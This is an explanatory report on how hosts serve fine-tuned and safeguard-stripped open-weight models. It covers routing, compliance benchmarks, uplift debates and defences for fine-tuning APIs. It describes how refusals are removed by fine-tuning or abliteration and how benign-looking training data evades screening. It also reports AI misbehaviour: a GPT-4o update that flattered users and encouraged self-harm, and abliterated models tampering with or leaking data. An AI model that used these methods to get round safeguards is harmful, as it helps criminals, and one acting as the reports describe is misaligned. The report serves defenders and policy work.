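# Misuse of fine-tuned and safeguard-stripped AI models served through hosted APIs

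## Modified models and the ways they are hosted

A large language model is a program that answers a prompt by predicting, piece by piece, the text that should follow. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model themselves. Some developers (the organisations that train models) keep their weights private and sell answers through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model over the internet. Others publish their weights, and anyone may download, run and change these open-weight models.

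A modified model is a released model whose weights someone has since changed. Much of this work is ordinary, such as a company training a model to write in its house style or know its product codes. But people also modify models to make them refuse less. If someone deliberately removes a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, the result is called a stripped model.

Few people own the hardware needed to run large models, so hosts run them on their own or rented machines and sell access through an API. The host may be the model's developer or a firm that had no part in making it. A host that serves a modified model takes over from the developer in deciding who may use it and what to do when a customer asks it for help with a crime. How much the host can see and do depends largely on where the weights came from and how many other companies sit between it and the user.

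### Safeguards inside the model and around it

The first stage of training teaches a model to continue text of every kind, including harmful text. Developers then train it further on conversations that show dangerous requests being declined, or they score its replies and adjust its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. After enough of this training, the model refuses much of what its developer wants it to refuse. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a separate component. Because it is a tendency rather than a fixed rule, the model sometimes answers a dangerous request that is phrased in an unusual way.

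Other safeguards operate outside the model. A classifier, which is a separate model, reads prompts or outputs and labels them harmful or harmless. A host may also verify a customer's identity before opening an account, have people review traffic that a classifier has flagged, and close accounts that break its acceptable use policy (the contract terms on what customers may not do). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the leading closed developers often combine such measures with refusal training, and that none of them gives reliable assurance once the weights are public. A developer can publish a filter alongside its weights, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filter off.

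A model may also fail to help because it does not know the answer, which developers can try to ensure by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. The evidence that Casper and colleagues review suggests that removing the data of a whole scientific field gives fairly durable protection, while filtering aimed at a simple propensity, such as refusing, does not. Even the first result is uncertain, since one attempt at filtering for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss proved ineffective. Removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge, so a stripped model answers far more questions but only with what it already knows.

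### What fine-tuning and abliteration change

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method, adds a relatively small number of new weights and trains only those (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning does. Suppose one of the model's tables of weights, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction to it, stored as two thin tables, B (4,096 rows by 16 columns) and A (16 rows by 4,096 columns). The model then computes with W + BA in place of W. Together B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many as W. The resulting file, called an adapter, is small enough that a host can keep one copy of the base model running and swap adapters in for different customers. LoRA does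 sacrifice some quality. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes it as cheaper and needing less data, but describes full fine-tuning as having higher potential.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals because they are encoded in its weights, which new training can overwrite. Examples that reward compliance with harmful requests teach the model to comply. Harmless examples can also weaken refusals, since the weights change while nothing reinforces refusing. Casper and colleagues cite experiments, several of them run through commercial fine-tuning APIs, that show both effects in models that were relatively safe at release. They also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. In their view, enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant designs can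 at best make them harder to remove.

Abliteration also suppresses a model's refusals, but by editing the weights directly, without retraining. When a model is about to refuse, a recognisable pattern tends to appear in its internal calculations. The edit stops this pattern from having its effect and leaves most of the model's other behaviour roughly unchanged.

Neither method changes the safeguards around the model. A classifier has its own weights, and an account check happens before the model receives a prompt. One host can therefore put a stripped model behind strict filters while another serves an unmodified model with none. Once a model's refusals are removed, a classifier has to catch every harmful request instead of only those the model fails to refuse.

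### Five hosting arrangements

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), a framework from a nonprofit coalition, originally addressed the organisations that train models. The coalition expanded it after public comment, and the later edition distinguishes between the organisation that trains an open model, the adapter who modifies it, the service that hosts it and the application developer who builds a product on it. One firm often fills several of these roles, and the roles are commonly combined in five ways.

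When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's API, the weights stay with the developer. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer picks a Gemini model, uploads a file of examples (Google recommends at least 100 to 500), chooses an adapter size and gets back an endpoint, which is an address to send prompts to. Google trains and hosts the tuned model, so it has both the model and the training data. OpenAI is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning and will stop accepting new jobs on January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page.

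A training platform for open-weight models can host a customer's modified model and also let the customer download it. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, runs one called Tinker. Its *OpenAI API Compatible Inference (in beta)* describes an endpoint that lets customers query any saved checkpoint of their model, even while training continues. The company intends the endpoint for testing and internal use, with little traffic. Its *Service Terms of Use*, revised in January 2026, say it may also let customers download open weights together with the changes they have made. The company reserves "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor what customers do, and it can suspend them immediately for breaking its acceptable use policy. Departing customers get 30 days to export stored models, unless the company removed them for a breach. Removal has little effect on someone who has already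 downloaded the weights.

Some platforms host fine-tuned models but do not let customers download them. Microsoft, for example, fine-tunes certain models from its catalogue for a customer and serves the result only to that customer, according to its *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. Microsoft does not share prompts with the model's original publisher, though it may share the customer's contact details and volume of use.

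In a community catalogue, customers use models that other people have modified and uploaded to a hub, a site that stores and distributes model files (Hugging Face is the best known). The host loads the models from there. Featherless offers tens of thousands of models this way and automatically adds any public Hugging Face model with at least 100 downloads. The threshold measures popularity, so under that rule a popular model stripped of its safeguards qualifies as easily as one tuned for medical notes. Featherless says that it never logs prompts or completions. Other hosts choose which models to offer. Abliteration.ai, for example, sells access to stripped models. The person who modified a model may have no dealings with the host and may know nothing about the people who use it.

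A customer can also bring the weights to a large cloud provider. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* takes a model that the customer has modified elsewhere and serves it through the same API as Amazon's other models, so the customer has no machines to manage. According to AWS's *Submit a model import job*, the service checks during the import that the model's architecture, the layout of its layers, is compatible. A model stripped of its safeguards has the same architecture as the original, so this check cannot tell them apart. AWS makes the customer responsible for complying with the model's licence and offers its own content filters as an optional feature.

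Last, customers can rent processors and run the model themselves. Featherless, which competes with this option, estimates that hardware able to run a 70-billion-parameter model typically costs more than $2 an hour. Microsoft sells a version that places the weights on dedicated virtual machines, with the customer managing the infrastructure. The owner of the machines knows who the customer is and can see how heavily the processors are being used, but it normally does not handle the prompts. A customer who sells other people access to the model becomes a host.

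In the table below, a party "can read" the prompts if they pass through its systems in readable form, whether or not anybody looks.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read the prompts | Who knows the customer's identity | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer's fine-tuning API | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, completely |
| Training platform that serves the result | The platform, and the customer if downloads are allowed | The platform, while it serves the model | The platform | The platform, except for copies already downloaded |
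| Community catalogue | The host, the hub and anyone who has downloaded the model | The host | The host, or only the router if there is one | The host, for its own service |
| Cloud running the customer's weights | The customer and the cloud | The cloud and the customer | The cloud knows the customer; only the customer knows its own users | The cloud, for its own service |
| Rented processors | The customer, on rented machines | The customer; normally not the machines' owner | The owner knows the tenant; only the tenant knows its own users | The owner, by ending the rental; the tenant, for its own users |

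One exception in the third column is Tinfoil, which hosts two open-weight models for the search company DuckDuckGo. It runs them in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the hardware whose contents the machine's operator cannot inspect. DuckDuckGo says Tinfoil cannot see the prompts or the replies.

A closed developer can take a model out of circulation, which is a larger difference than the last column shows. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outsiders found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. When a host drops a stripped open-weight model, it ends only its own involvement, and the customer can look for another host.

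### Routers, resellers and the path of one request

Many customers reach hosts only through a router, which passes each request to one of several hosts. OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 hosts through a single API key, the secret code that identifies an account. If several hosts serve the model and the customer has stated no preference, the router first moves any host with a significant outage in the past 30 seconds to the back of the queue. It then picks among the cheaper of the rest, weighting each by one over the square of its price. A host charging $1 per million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) is therefore nine times as likely to be tried first as one charging $3. If a host fails, the router tries the next.

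Customers can override the default routing and name the hosts they will accept. If they don't, different companies may answer their consecutive requests, so that no single host sees them all.

A reseller adds a similar but less structured layer. It buys access under its own account and resells it, so the host sees one large customer and may not know that others are using the account.

Suppose a small company has built a writing assistant on a modified open-weight model, which it accesses through OpenRouter. A user signs in with an email address and types a question, and the company can see both. Its software adds the company's API key and, if the company follows OpenRouter's advice, a stable code that stands for the user, then sends the request to OpenRouter.

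OpenRouter can now see the question, the code and the company's account, but does not need the email address. It scans the text in transit for child sexual abuse material and records metadata such as the number of tokens and the response time. By default, it does not store the text, except when the scan flags material or when certain hosts require retention to prevent abuse. Each host handles its copy under its own policy, and OpenRouter publishes these policies so that customers can avoid hosts they dislike.

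The host can read the whole question without knowing who wrote it. If the host requires a user identity, the router sends a hashed one, a scrambled value computed partly from the company's code for that user, according to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*. If the company supplied no code, all of its users share one identity, so a block triggered by one user can shut out the others. The company could identify the user, and the router could identify the company. The developer of the original model sees none of this unless it is also the host.

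Billing can also be handled by a company other than the host. Hugging Face runs a router that sends its users' requests to outside hosts, and its *How to be registered as an inference provider on the Hub?* requires each host to attach an identification number to every response. Once a minute, Hugging Face's system queries the host for the cost of each numbered request, in batches of up to 10,000, and Hugging Face then charges its users. Users need an account with the host only if they choose to supply their own key for it, in which case the host knows who the customer is. Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* page states that the company does not store the body of routed requests or responses and keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days.

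Some routers try to help hosts tell individual users apart. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes an opaque code of up to 64 characters that stays with a request even when the router switches hosts, so that a host can act against one abuser without affecting everyone on the same account. OpenAI recommends such codes as a stable way to trace activity to one end user. Vercel's list of recipients covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and those that Meta serves, but no community-catalogue host.

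## How much harm a hosted model without safeguards adds

A stripped model will usually help with a crime if someone asks it to, but the host that serves it may add a great deal of harm or almost none. The customer might have got the same help by rewording the request to an ordinary chatbot, by running a copy of the model at home or by searching the web. An estimate therefore has to cover what the model can do, how readily it complies and what hosting adds. Roughly:

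added harm ≈ R × (p₁ − p₀) × u

R is the number of harmful requests that reach the stripped model only because someone hosts it, minus those the host blocks. The stripped model answers a share p₁ of these requests, and an ordinary hosted model would have answered a share p₀. Uplift, u, is the average harm an answer makes possible beyond what the same person could do with public sources.

Nobody has measured R or u well, but the formula is still useful because its terms multiply, so one small term limits the product. If an ordinary model already answers nine in ten harmful requests, removing its refusals can add only one more in ten. Removing refusals also adds very little when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

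### What an open model can do

The best recent evidence on capability is about hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights became public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the main test, in which the model started with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and had to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

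K3 did worse at writing exploits, the programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. On 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on an average of 20.

The simulated network had no active defenders, carried no penalty for setting off alarms and was built with a way through. One success in ten means that K3 can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network once somebody has given it access. The testers called the work preliminary and based their overall score for K3 only on the exploit benchmark. They also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so p₀ for hacking was already high before anyone had stripped the model.

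Open models are also catching up. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June, reached step 11 of the same attack. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, AISI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones in this field by four to seven months, down from six to ten. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the July scores probably understate what a host could offer now.

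### What abliteration changes besides refusals

These tests used K3's original weights. The results apply to a stripped copy only if stripping preserves the model's abilities, and on written exams it nearly does. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) abliterated 24 models and found that scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports changes of a point or less on three general benchmarks, but a drop of 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

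Results are much less clear-cut when the model has to act as an agent, running commands and reading their output over many steps. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) compared original and abliterated versions of two open models on 78 tasks involving flaws in web applications and 120 that required triggering a known bug in source code.

| Model and task set | Original: tasks solved | Abliterated: tasks solved |
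|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, web applications (78) | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek, source code (120) | 17 | 19 |
| GLM, web applications (78) | 23 | 23 |
| GLM, source code (120) | 22 | 36 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and it would not have been if a single task had come out differently. It also reversed when Zabihi and Pelaseyed looked at runs of the same 120 tasks through commercial hosts, where the original GLM solved 69 and the abliterated one 56. The hosted runs used different software and possibly different weights, so they don't refute the gain. But customers who pay for an "uncensored" model have no good reason to expect it to be better at hacking.

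*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) found a bigger difference in one model family. An uncensored version of Google's Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0% of runs on small security tasks, against 0.7% for the original. But the uncensored version was also better at ordinary coding, and the original had not been refusing, so the loss of refusals does not explain the gap well. In the Qwen family, the stripped version did worse than the original, succeeding in 2.0% of runs against 5.3%, and a stripped Llama could not use the tools properly at all. Zabihi and Pelaseyed similarly found no refusals in the excerpts they checked from 650 runs of the original models, though the excerpts left out most of the text. If ordinary open models seldom refuse this kind of work, removing their safeguards adds little harm.

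Abliteration can also alter behaviour unrelated to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had original and abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model bet each week for 18 weeks on whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall. The original models never refused the task. Across 21,600 decisions, the abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both abliterated models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose clearly in Qwen. None of the models could predict the market. The experiment covers one task, in Polish, with models abliterated by a single publisher, and Fafuła grants that the optimism may be a general cheerfulness with no special link to risk.

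*ToolAlignBench* (2026) tests how models act when they come across evidence of wrongdoing while working with company documents. The original Mistral-24B contacted outsiders in 27.5% of such cases, and abliteration cut that rate by 99%. After abliteration, tampering and leaking of data became less common in two model families and more common in two others, so a host can't tell from the label "abliterated" whether a given model has become more or less likely to do these things. This matters most to the host's honest customers, who may give the model real work assuming it is the original without the refusals.

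### How readily models comply

In July 2026, the London-based nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot benchmark for terrorist misuse of AI models. Its testers put requests based on real terrorist activity to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. They wrote three versions of each request, in which the user declares a wish to cause harm, gives no purpose, or claims to be a researcher. Each test consisted of one prompt and one response.

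According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), 57% of model responses were full refusals. Another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a count of refusal phrases would score them as safe. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research, with the same technical content, raised compliance from 17% to 42%, so a host learns little from a customer's stated purpose. Two models stripped of safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

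Those two models are among the 27, so they raise the averages. If every model received about the same number of prompts, and the stripped ones complied equally often whatever purpose the user stated, the other 25 complied about 11% of the time when the user admitted to a harmful aim and 38% when the user claimed to be a researcher. On those assumptions, stripping a model multiplies the answers a user gets by nearly nine if the user admits to a harmful aim, but by only about two and a half if the user falsely claims to be a researcher. The smaller figure better reflects what a host adds, since lying about one's purpose takes no skill.

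Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because the test used only English prompts, covered 26 of roughly 150 kinds of misuse and allowed no follow-up questions, whereas a real user can try again after a refusal. This argument applies mainly to the ordinary models. A stripped model that already complies with everything can't comply more often, so persistent users would narrow the gap between ordinary and stripped models. The test also included only two stripped models, which is a very small sample.

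Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a larger sample in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, putting 55 harmful prompts to 84 "uncensored" models and 22 ordinary ones. They counted a response as compliant if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases.

| Type of request | Ordinary models complied | Uncensored models complied |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 30% | 89% |
| Fraud and deception | 25% | 79% |
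| Physical harm | 22% | 68% |
| Child abuse | 21% | 66% |
| Adult content | 15% | 40% |
| All 11 types | 23% | 69% |

A response can avoid stock refusal phrases and still be useless, so Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The uncensored models averaged 4.24 and the ordinary ones 1.94. Among the models made by abliteration, compliance was 68%, compared with 13% for the originals. The study of court models found a similar increase, from 14.5% to 55.5%, on another set of harmful requests. The value of p₁ evidently depends on the model and the questions, and 100% is at the top of the range.

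### What hosting adds

The largest open models are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.56 terabytes (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*). Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need twelve of them. Processing prompts takes more memory, so in practice an operator would use two servers with eight chips each. Even the smaller "Flash" models that Zabihi and Pelaseyed tested ran on eight H200s or four of the newer B200s.

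Suppose a host charges $5 per million tokens for a stripped model of this size. A customer who sends 1,000 requests, each using 3,000 tokens for the prompt and answer together, pays $15. Suppose also that an eight-chip server costs about $300,000 and that renting a chip costs about $3 an hour. Buying two servers would cost $600,000, the price of 40 million such requests. Renting sixteen chips would cost $48 an hour, so $15 would pay for about 19 minutes, part of which would be spent loading the weights.

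The prices are assumptions, but either could be wrong by a factor of two without making it look sensible to own the hardware at home. Renting may well be cheaper than paying a host for a criminal group with millions of messages to write, because the group can keep sixteen chips busy and spread the cost across all the messages. Someone with a few hundred questions can't do this, so hosting makes the most difference to small, casual or impulsive users of very large models.

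A host that serves a small model without safeguards saves its customers little effort, because they could remove the safeguards themselves. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, says in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that anybody with a $400 laptop can now remove a model's refusals. One free tool, Heretic, needs two lines of instructions and can finish in minutes.

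Requests to a hosted model pass through the host, so the host can spot and stop abuse that nobody would see on a private machine. This counts in the host's favour when an abuser moves from a home computer to a host that monitors for abuse.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people who misuse a hosted model, 80 would have given up without it and 20 would have run the model themselves. If the host stops a tenth of each group before they do any harm, it lets through 72 people who would have given up and stops 2 who would have run the model themselves. Assuming everyone does equal harm, the host must stop 80% of each group to avoid adding net harm, because 16 of the 80 then get through and 16 of the 20 are stopped. Under that assumption, the share of abusers a host must stop always equals the share who would have given up without the hosted model.

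The people who would have given up are probably less capable than those who can set up their own servers, so each may do less damage, which lowers the bar. But careful criminals will avoid a host known to monitor its traffic, which raises the bar again. The bar is irrelevant for a host that neither reads nor filters its traffic, because such a host stops almost nobody. A host might also object that the 80 would have gone to a competitor such as Abliteration.ai, which may be true for any single host but can't be true for all hosts together.

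### Documented misuse, hosted and local

Lin and colleagues tried to count the models and the services built on them. They labeled 11,598 of 17,104 candidates on Hugging Face as uncensored, based on the models' descriptions, training data and ancestry. Nearly three quarters of those are compressed copies of other models, and only 548 came from abliteration. The label also includes models that never had safeguards, such as the most downloaded one, Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with almost 20 million downloads. Hugging Face now lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public.

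Lin and colleagues' evidence of hosted use is 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code (some did both). Muah.AI, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, charged from $19.99 a month and hid the origin of its models by renaming them. Its rules forbade role-play involving child sexual abuse, but Lin and colleagues describe users disguising such prompts to get past the rules. They class all sexual role-play as malicious, including role-play that is legal for adults, so the 37 services can't all be counted as criminal.

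By contrast, most of the 229 applications found on the code-sharing site GitHub were harmless programs for people to run themselves. The 14 judged malicious offered "not safe for work" role-play or stories, and one of them was a chatbot that imitated Hitler. Of the 32 listings about uncensored models found on three criminal forums, about 20 advertised applications. The rest gave readers instructions and working scripts for building their own, as a free alternative to paid services such as WormGPT.

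Most recorded cases of AI-assisted violence involve ordinary chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, though AI did not necessarily cause those deaths, and the attackers might have done the same without help. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) gives examples, and the only tool it names in them is ChatGPT, a closed, hosted model with its safeguards in place. A 16-year-old in Finland used ChatGPT to write a manifesto before stabbing classmates in May 2025. British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by the 18-year-old who carried out a school shooting there in February 2026.

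Reports of violent or criminal use of stripped models are still anecdotal. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI how much explosive would destroy Trump Tower, and on a cybercrime forum, one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted to make scam calls. Neither report shows that an attack or scam followed. But the lack of firmer cases is only weak evidence that such use is rare, because investigators find chat logs where a company has kept them, and a model run on a private laptop may leave no logs.

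### The dispute over uplift

Many terrorism researchers doubt that AI gives attackers much they couldn't already get. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at a Singapore research school, points out in the DW report that instructions for bombs and 3D-printed guns are fairly easy to find online, and he does not expect AI by itself to make attacks more successful. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, agrees that a determined person will eventually find most of the information, but says models let people get it faster and more easily, which helps those who lacked the time or the ability.

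To test this, the pilot's testers had an AI agent run the equivalent web searches for a prompt, then graded how much further the model's answer went. This is better than assuming that any harmful answer is uplift, but it compares only the texts, so it can't show that someone with the better text would get further in practice. A beginner may also be unable to spot a wrong step in a confidently worded answer, and the loss of truthfulness in the court-model experiment suggests that stripping safeguards could make such errors more common.

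More interestingly, Hadley claims that a chatbot can act as a coach, because unlike a manual it can answer questions and encourage a user who is losing heart. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told Michigan Public that some abliterated models respond with bubbly enthusiasm when a user talks about building a bomb. Counting the facts a model provides that are missing from the web would not measure this effect. So far, though, the evidence for it is a plausible story and some alarming demonstrations. Emily Klein, an analyst at Moonshot, a US organisation that works against online extremism (unrelated to the AI company), says there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists.

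A separate objection is that terrorists like simple tools. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) give the example of the Provisional IRA, which timed its bombs with a cheap Swiss gadget made to remind drivers about parking meters. They say attackers have kept to knives and vehicles while governments worried about more exotic weapons, and that Al-Qaida spent heavily on chemical and biological research but never showed a serious ability to use the results. They accept that AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but they find little evidence of new capabilities.

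Tech Against Terrorism answers that groups need not develop anything, because they can take an open model, strip its safeguards and run it offline where nobody can watch. That addresses the claim that AI is too sophisticated for terrorists to bother with, but not the harder part of the objection, which is that making and delivering a weapon takes materials and practical skill. The argument also applies better to models run offline than to hosted ones. A hosted model is the simplest version to use, but it leaves records with another company, and attackers also value concealment. Those who plan carefully have reason to avoid hosts, so the attackers who do use them are careless, impulsive or young.

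CSIS, a Washington think tank, takes a middle position in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expecting the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Research on ordinary crime suggests the same. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found that unskilled offenders get little from AI coding assistants because ready-made scripts already serve them better. The offenders who use the assistants are mostly skilled, and they use them to replace routine steps such as checking code for errors. The real disruption they saw was in running networks of fake accounts and writing the opening messages of scams. This work needs no rare knowledge, so the model's capability is no obstacle. Each message does little harm on its own, so the harm comes from volume, and at the assumed price a host would supply a thousand 3,000-token conversations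 with potential victims for $15.

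## Screening a fine-tuned model before it is served

A host that fine-tunes a model for a customer can check the uploaded training data for misuse, protect the model before or during training, and test the result before deciding whether to release it, restrict it or refuse to serve it. A community catalogue or a cloud import service receives the finished weights without the training data, so it can only test the model and make the same decision.

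### How easily fine-tuning weakens safeguards

In 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained the model on ten harmful requests paired with answers that complied, for less than $0.20. They gave the model 330 other requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's or Meta's policies forbid, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% before the training to 88.8% after it. Training Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples raised its share from 0.3% to 50.0%. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, the training never set off OpenAI's safety checks.

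Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the models' safeguards. One pass through Alpaca, a popular collection of about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. More aggressive training settings generally weakened the safeguards further. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its refusals while learning something else, or that training it to be helpful makes it less cautious. A school that fine-tuned a homework helper this way would probably not notice the change, because the model would still help with homework.

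Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by several of the same researchers, concluded that fine-tuning APIs make the risks of closed models much closer to those of open models. It also warned that no available safeguard was guaranteed to prevent harmful customisation.

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues tested. It set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On May 7, 2026, it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. After January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

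OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the closure and does not mention safety. According to Tessl, a company that makes tools for software developers, OpenAI told customers by email that its newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning. The closure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI found the service impossible to protect.

Some closed models remain open to fine-tuning. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed these:

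- OpenAI: GPT-4.1 in three sizes, and the reasoning model o4-mini
- Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Pro
- Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon Bedrock

OpenAI's part of the list has shrunk since then. It scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model for shutdown in October 2026, leaving GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Those two are available only to active customers until January. For most other models, fine-tuning means starting from open weights, and any screening has to come from the host that does the training.

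### Reading the training data

The obvious check is to run a classifier over the uploaded file, but how well this works depends heavily on the classifier. Qi and colleagues tried several on 100 plainly harmful examples. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and two other widely used tools did no better on the requests. GPT-4, given the policies and a grading scale, flagged all 100 examples. A host that uses a capable model to screen files can therefore expect to catch customers who make no effort to hide harmful data.

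A provider that screens training data can't expect to catch datasets with no overtly harmful content. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten such examples, and fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 0% to as much as 87.3%. None of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged them. The Alpaca dataset contained nothing to flag. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues found that checking samples one at a time is fundamentally limited, because individually harmless samples can add up to a harmful dataset.

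Reading the data is also a problem for honest customers such as hospitals and law firms, which may be fine-tuning on records they have promised to keep confidential. The host's own contract may limit what the host can inspect. Some hosts' contracts make customers responsible for their training data, which assigns blame but does not help the host detect harmful data.

### Protecting the model before and during training

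Most research on protected training uses the same simple set-up. A customer uploads n examples. A share p are harmful requests with compliant answers, the rest are ordinary examples of some task, and the host cannot separate the two. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.2, the file would hold 200 harmful examples and, say, 800 maths problems.

After training, researchers measure the model's accuracy on the customer's task and its harmful rate, which is usually the share of its answers to new malicious requests that a classifier labels harmful. A defence has to do well on both measures, because a host could keep the harmful rate low by not training the model.

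The set-up is common, but the experiments vary. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) looked at 24 defences published within about a year and found that more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence had used, so a host can't choose a defence by ranking the published results.

Three defences from 2026 show the main approaches. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, protect the model both before and during the customer's training. Before any customer arrives, the host trains the model to refuse harmful requests while rehearsing an attack. Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the answers it is meant to learn. At each step, the host calculates the small change in the weights that would most reduce the loss on harmful answers:

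drop = L(θ) − L(θ′)

Here L is the loss on harmful answers, θ are the current weights, and θ′ are the weights after the simulated change. The host then trains the model to make the drop in L from θ to θ′ smaller, so that harmful examples uploaded later have less effect. It also trains the model to keep refusing after the simulated change.

When the customer's data arrives, Antibody gives each example a weight. The host compares how likely the model is to give the customer's answer with how likely it is to give a stock refusal:

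r = log(probability of the customer's answer ÷ probability of a refusal)

An example's share of the training step is proportional to e^r (with the method's one adjustable setting at 1). Suppose a batch holds three maths problems with r = 2 and one harmful request with r = −2. In ordinary training, each would count for 25%. Under Antibody, the maths problems count for about 33% each and the harmful request for 0.6%. The method relies on the model's tendency to refuse, so it does little to reduce the weight of examples that weaken refusals but don't look like something to refuse.

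On Llama-2-7B, with 1,000 examples and p = 0.2, ordinary fine-tuning on school maths produced a harmful rate of 23.9%. The rate fell to 13.0% with rehearsal of the attack, 4.4% with weighting of the examples, and 1.2% with training to keep refusing after the simulated change. Accuracy rose from 10.9% to 15.1%. Antibody did much worse when the customer's data consisted of general instructions, with a harmful rate of 24.2%. This result is more relevant to a host whose customers mostly build general assistants. General instructions may resemble harmful requests more than maths problems do, but Nguyen and colleagues also trained five times as long on them, so the cause is unclear.

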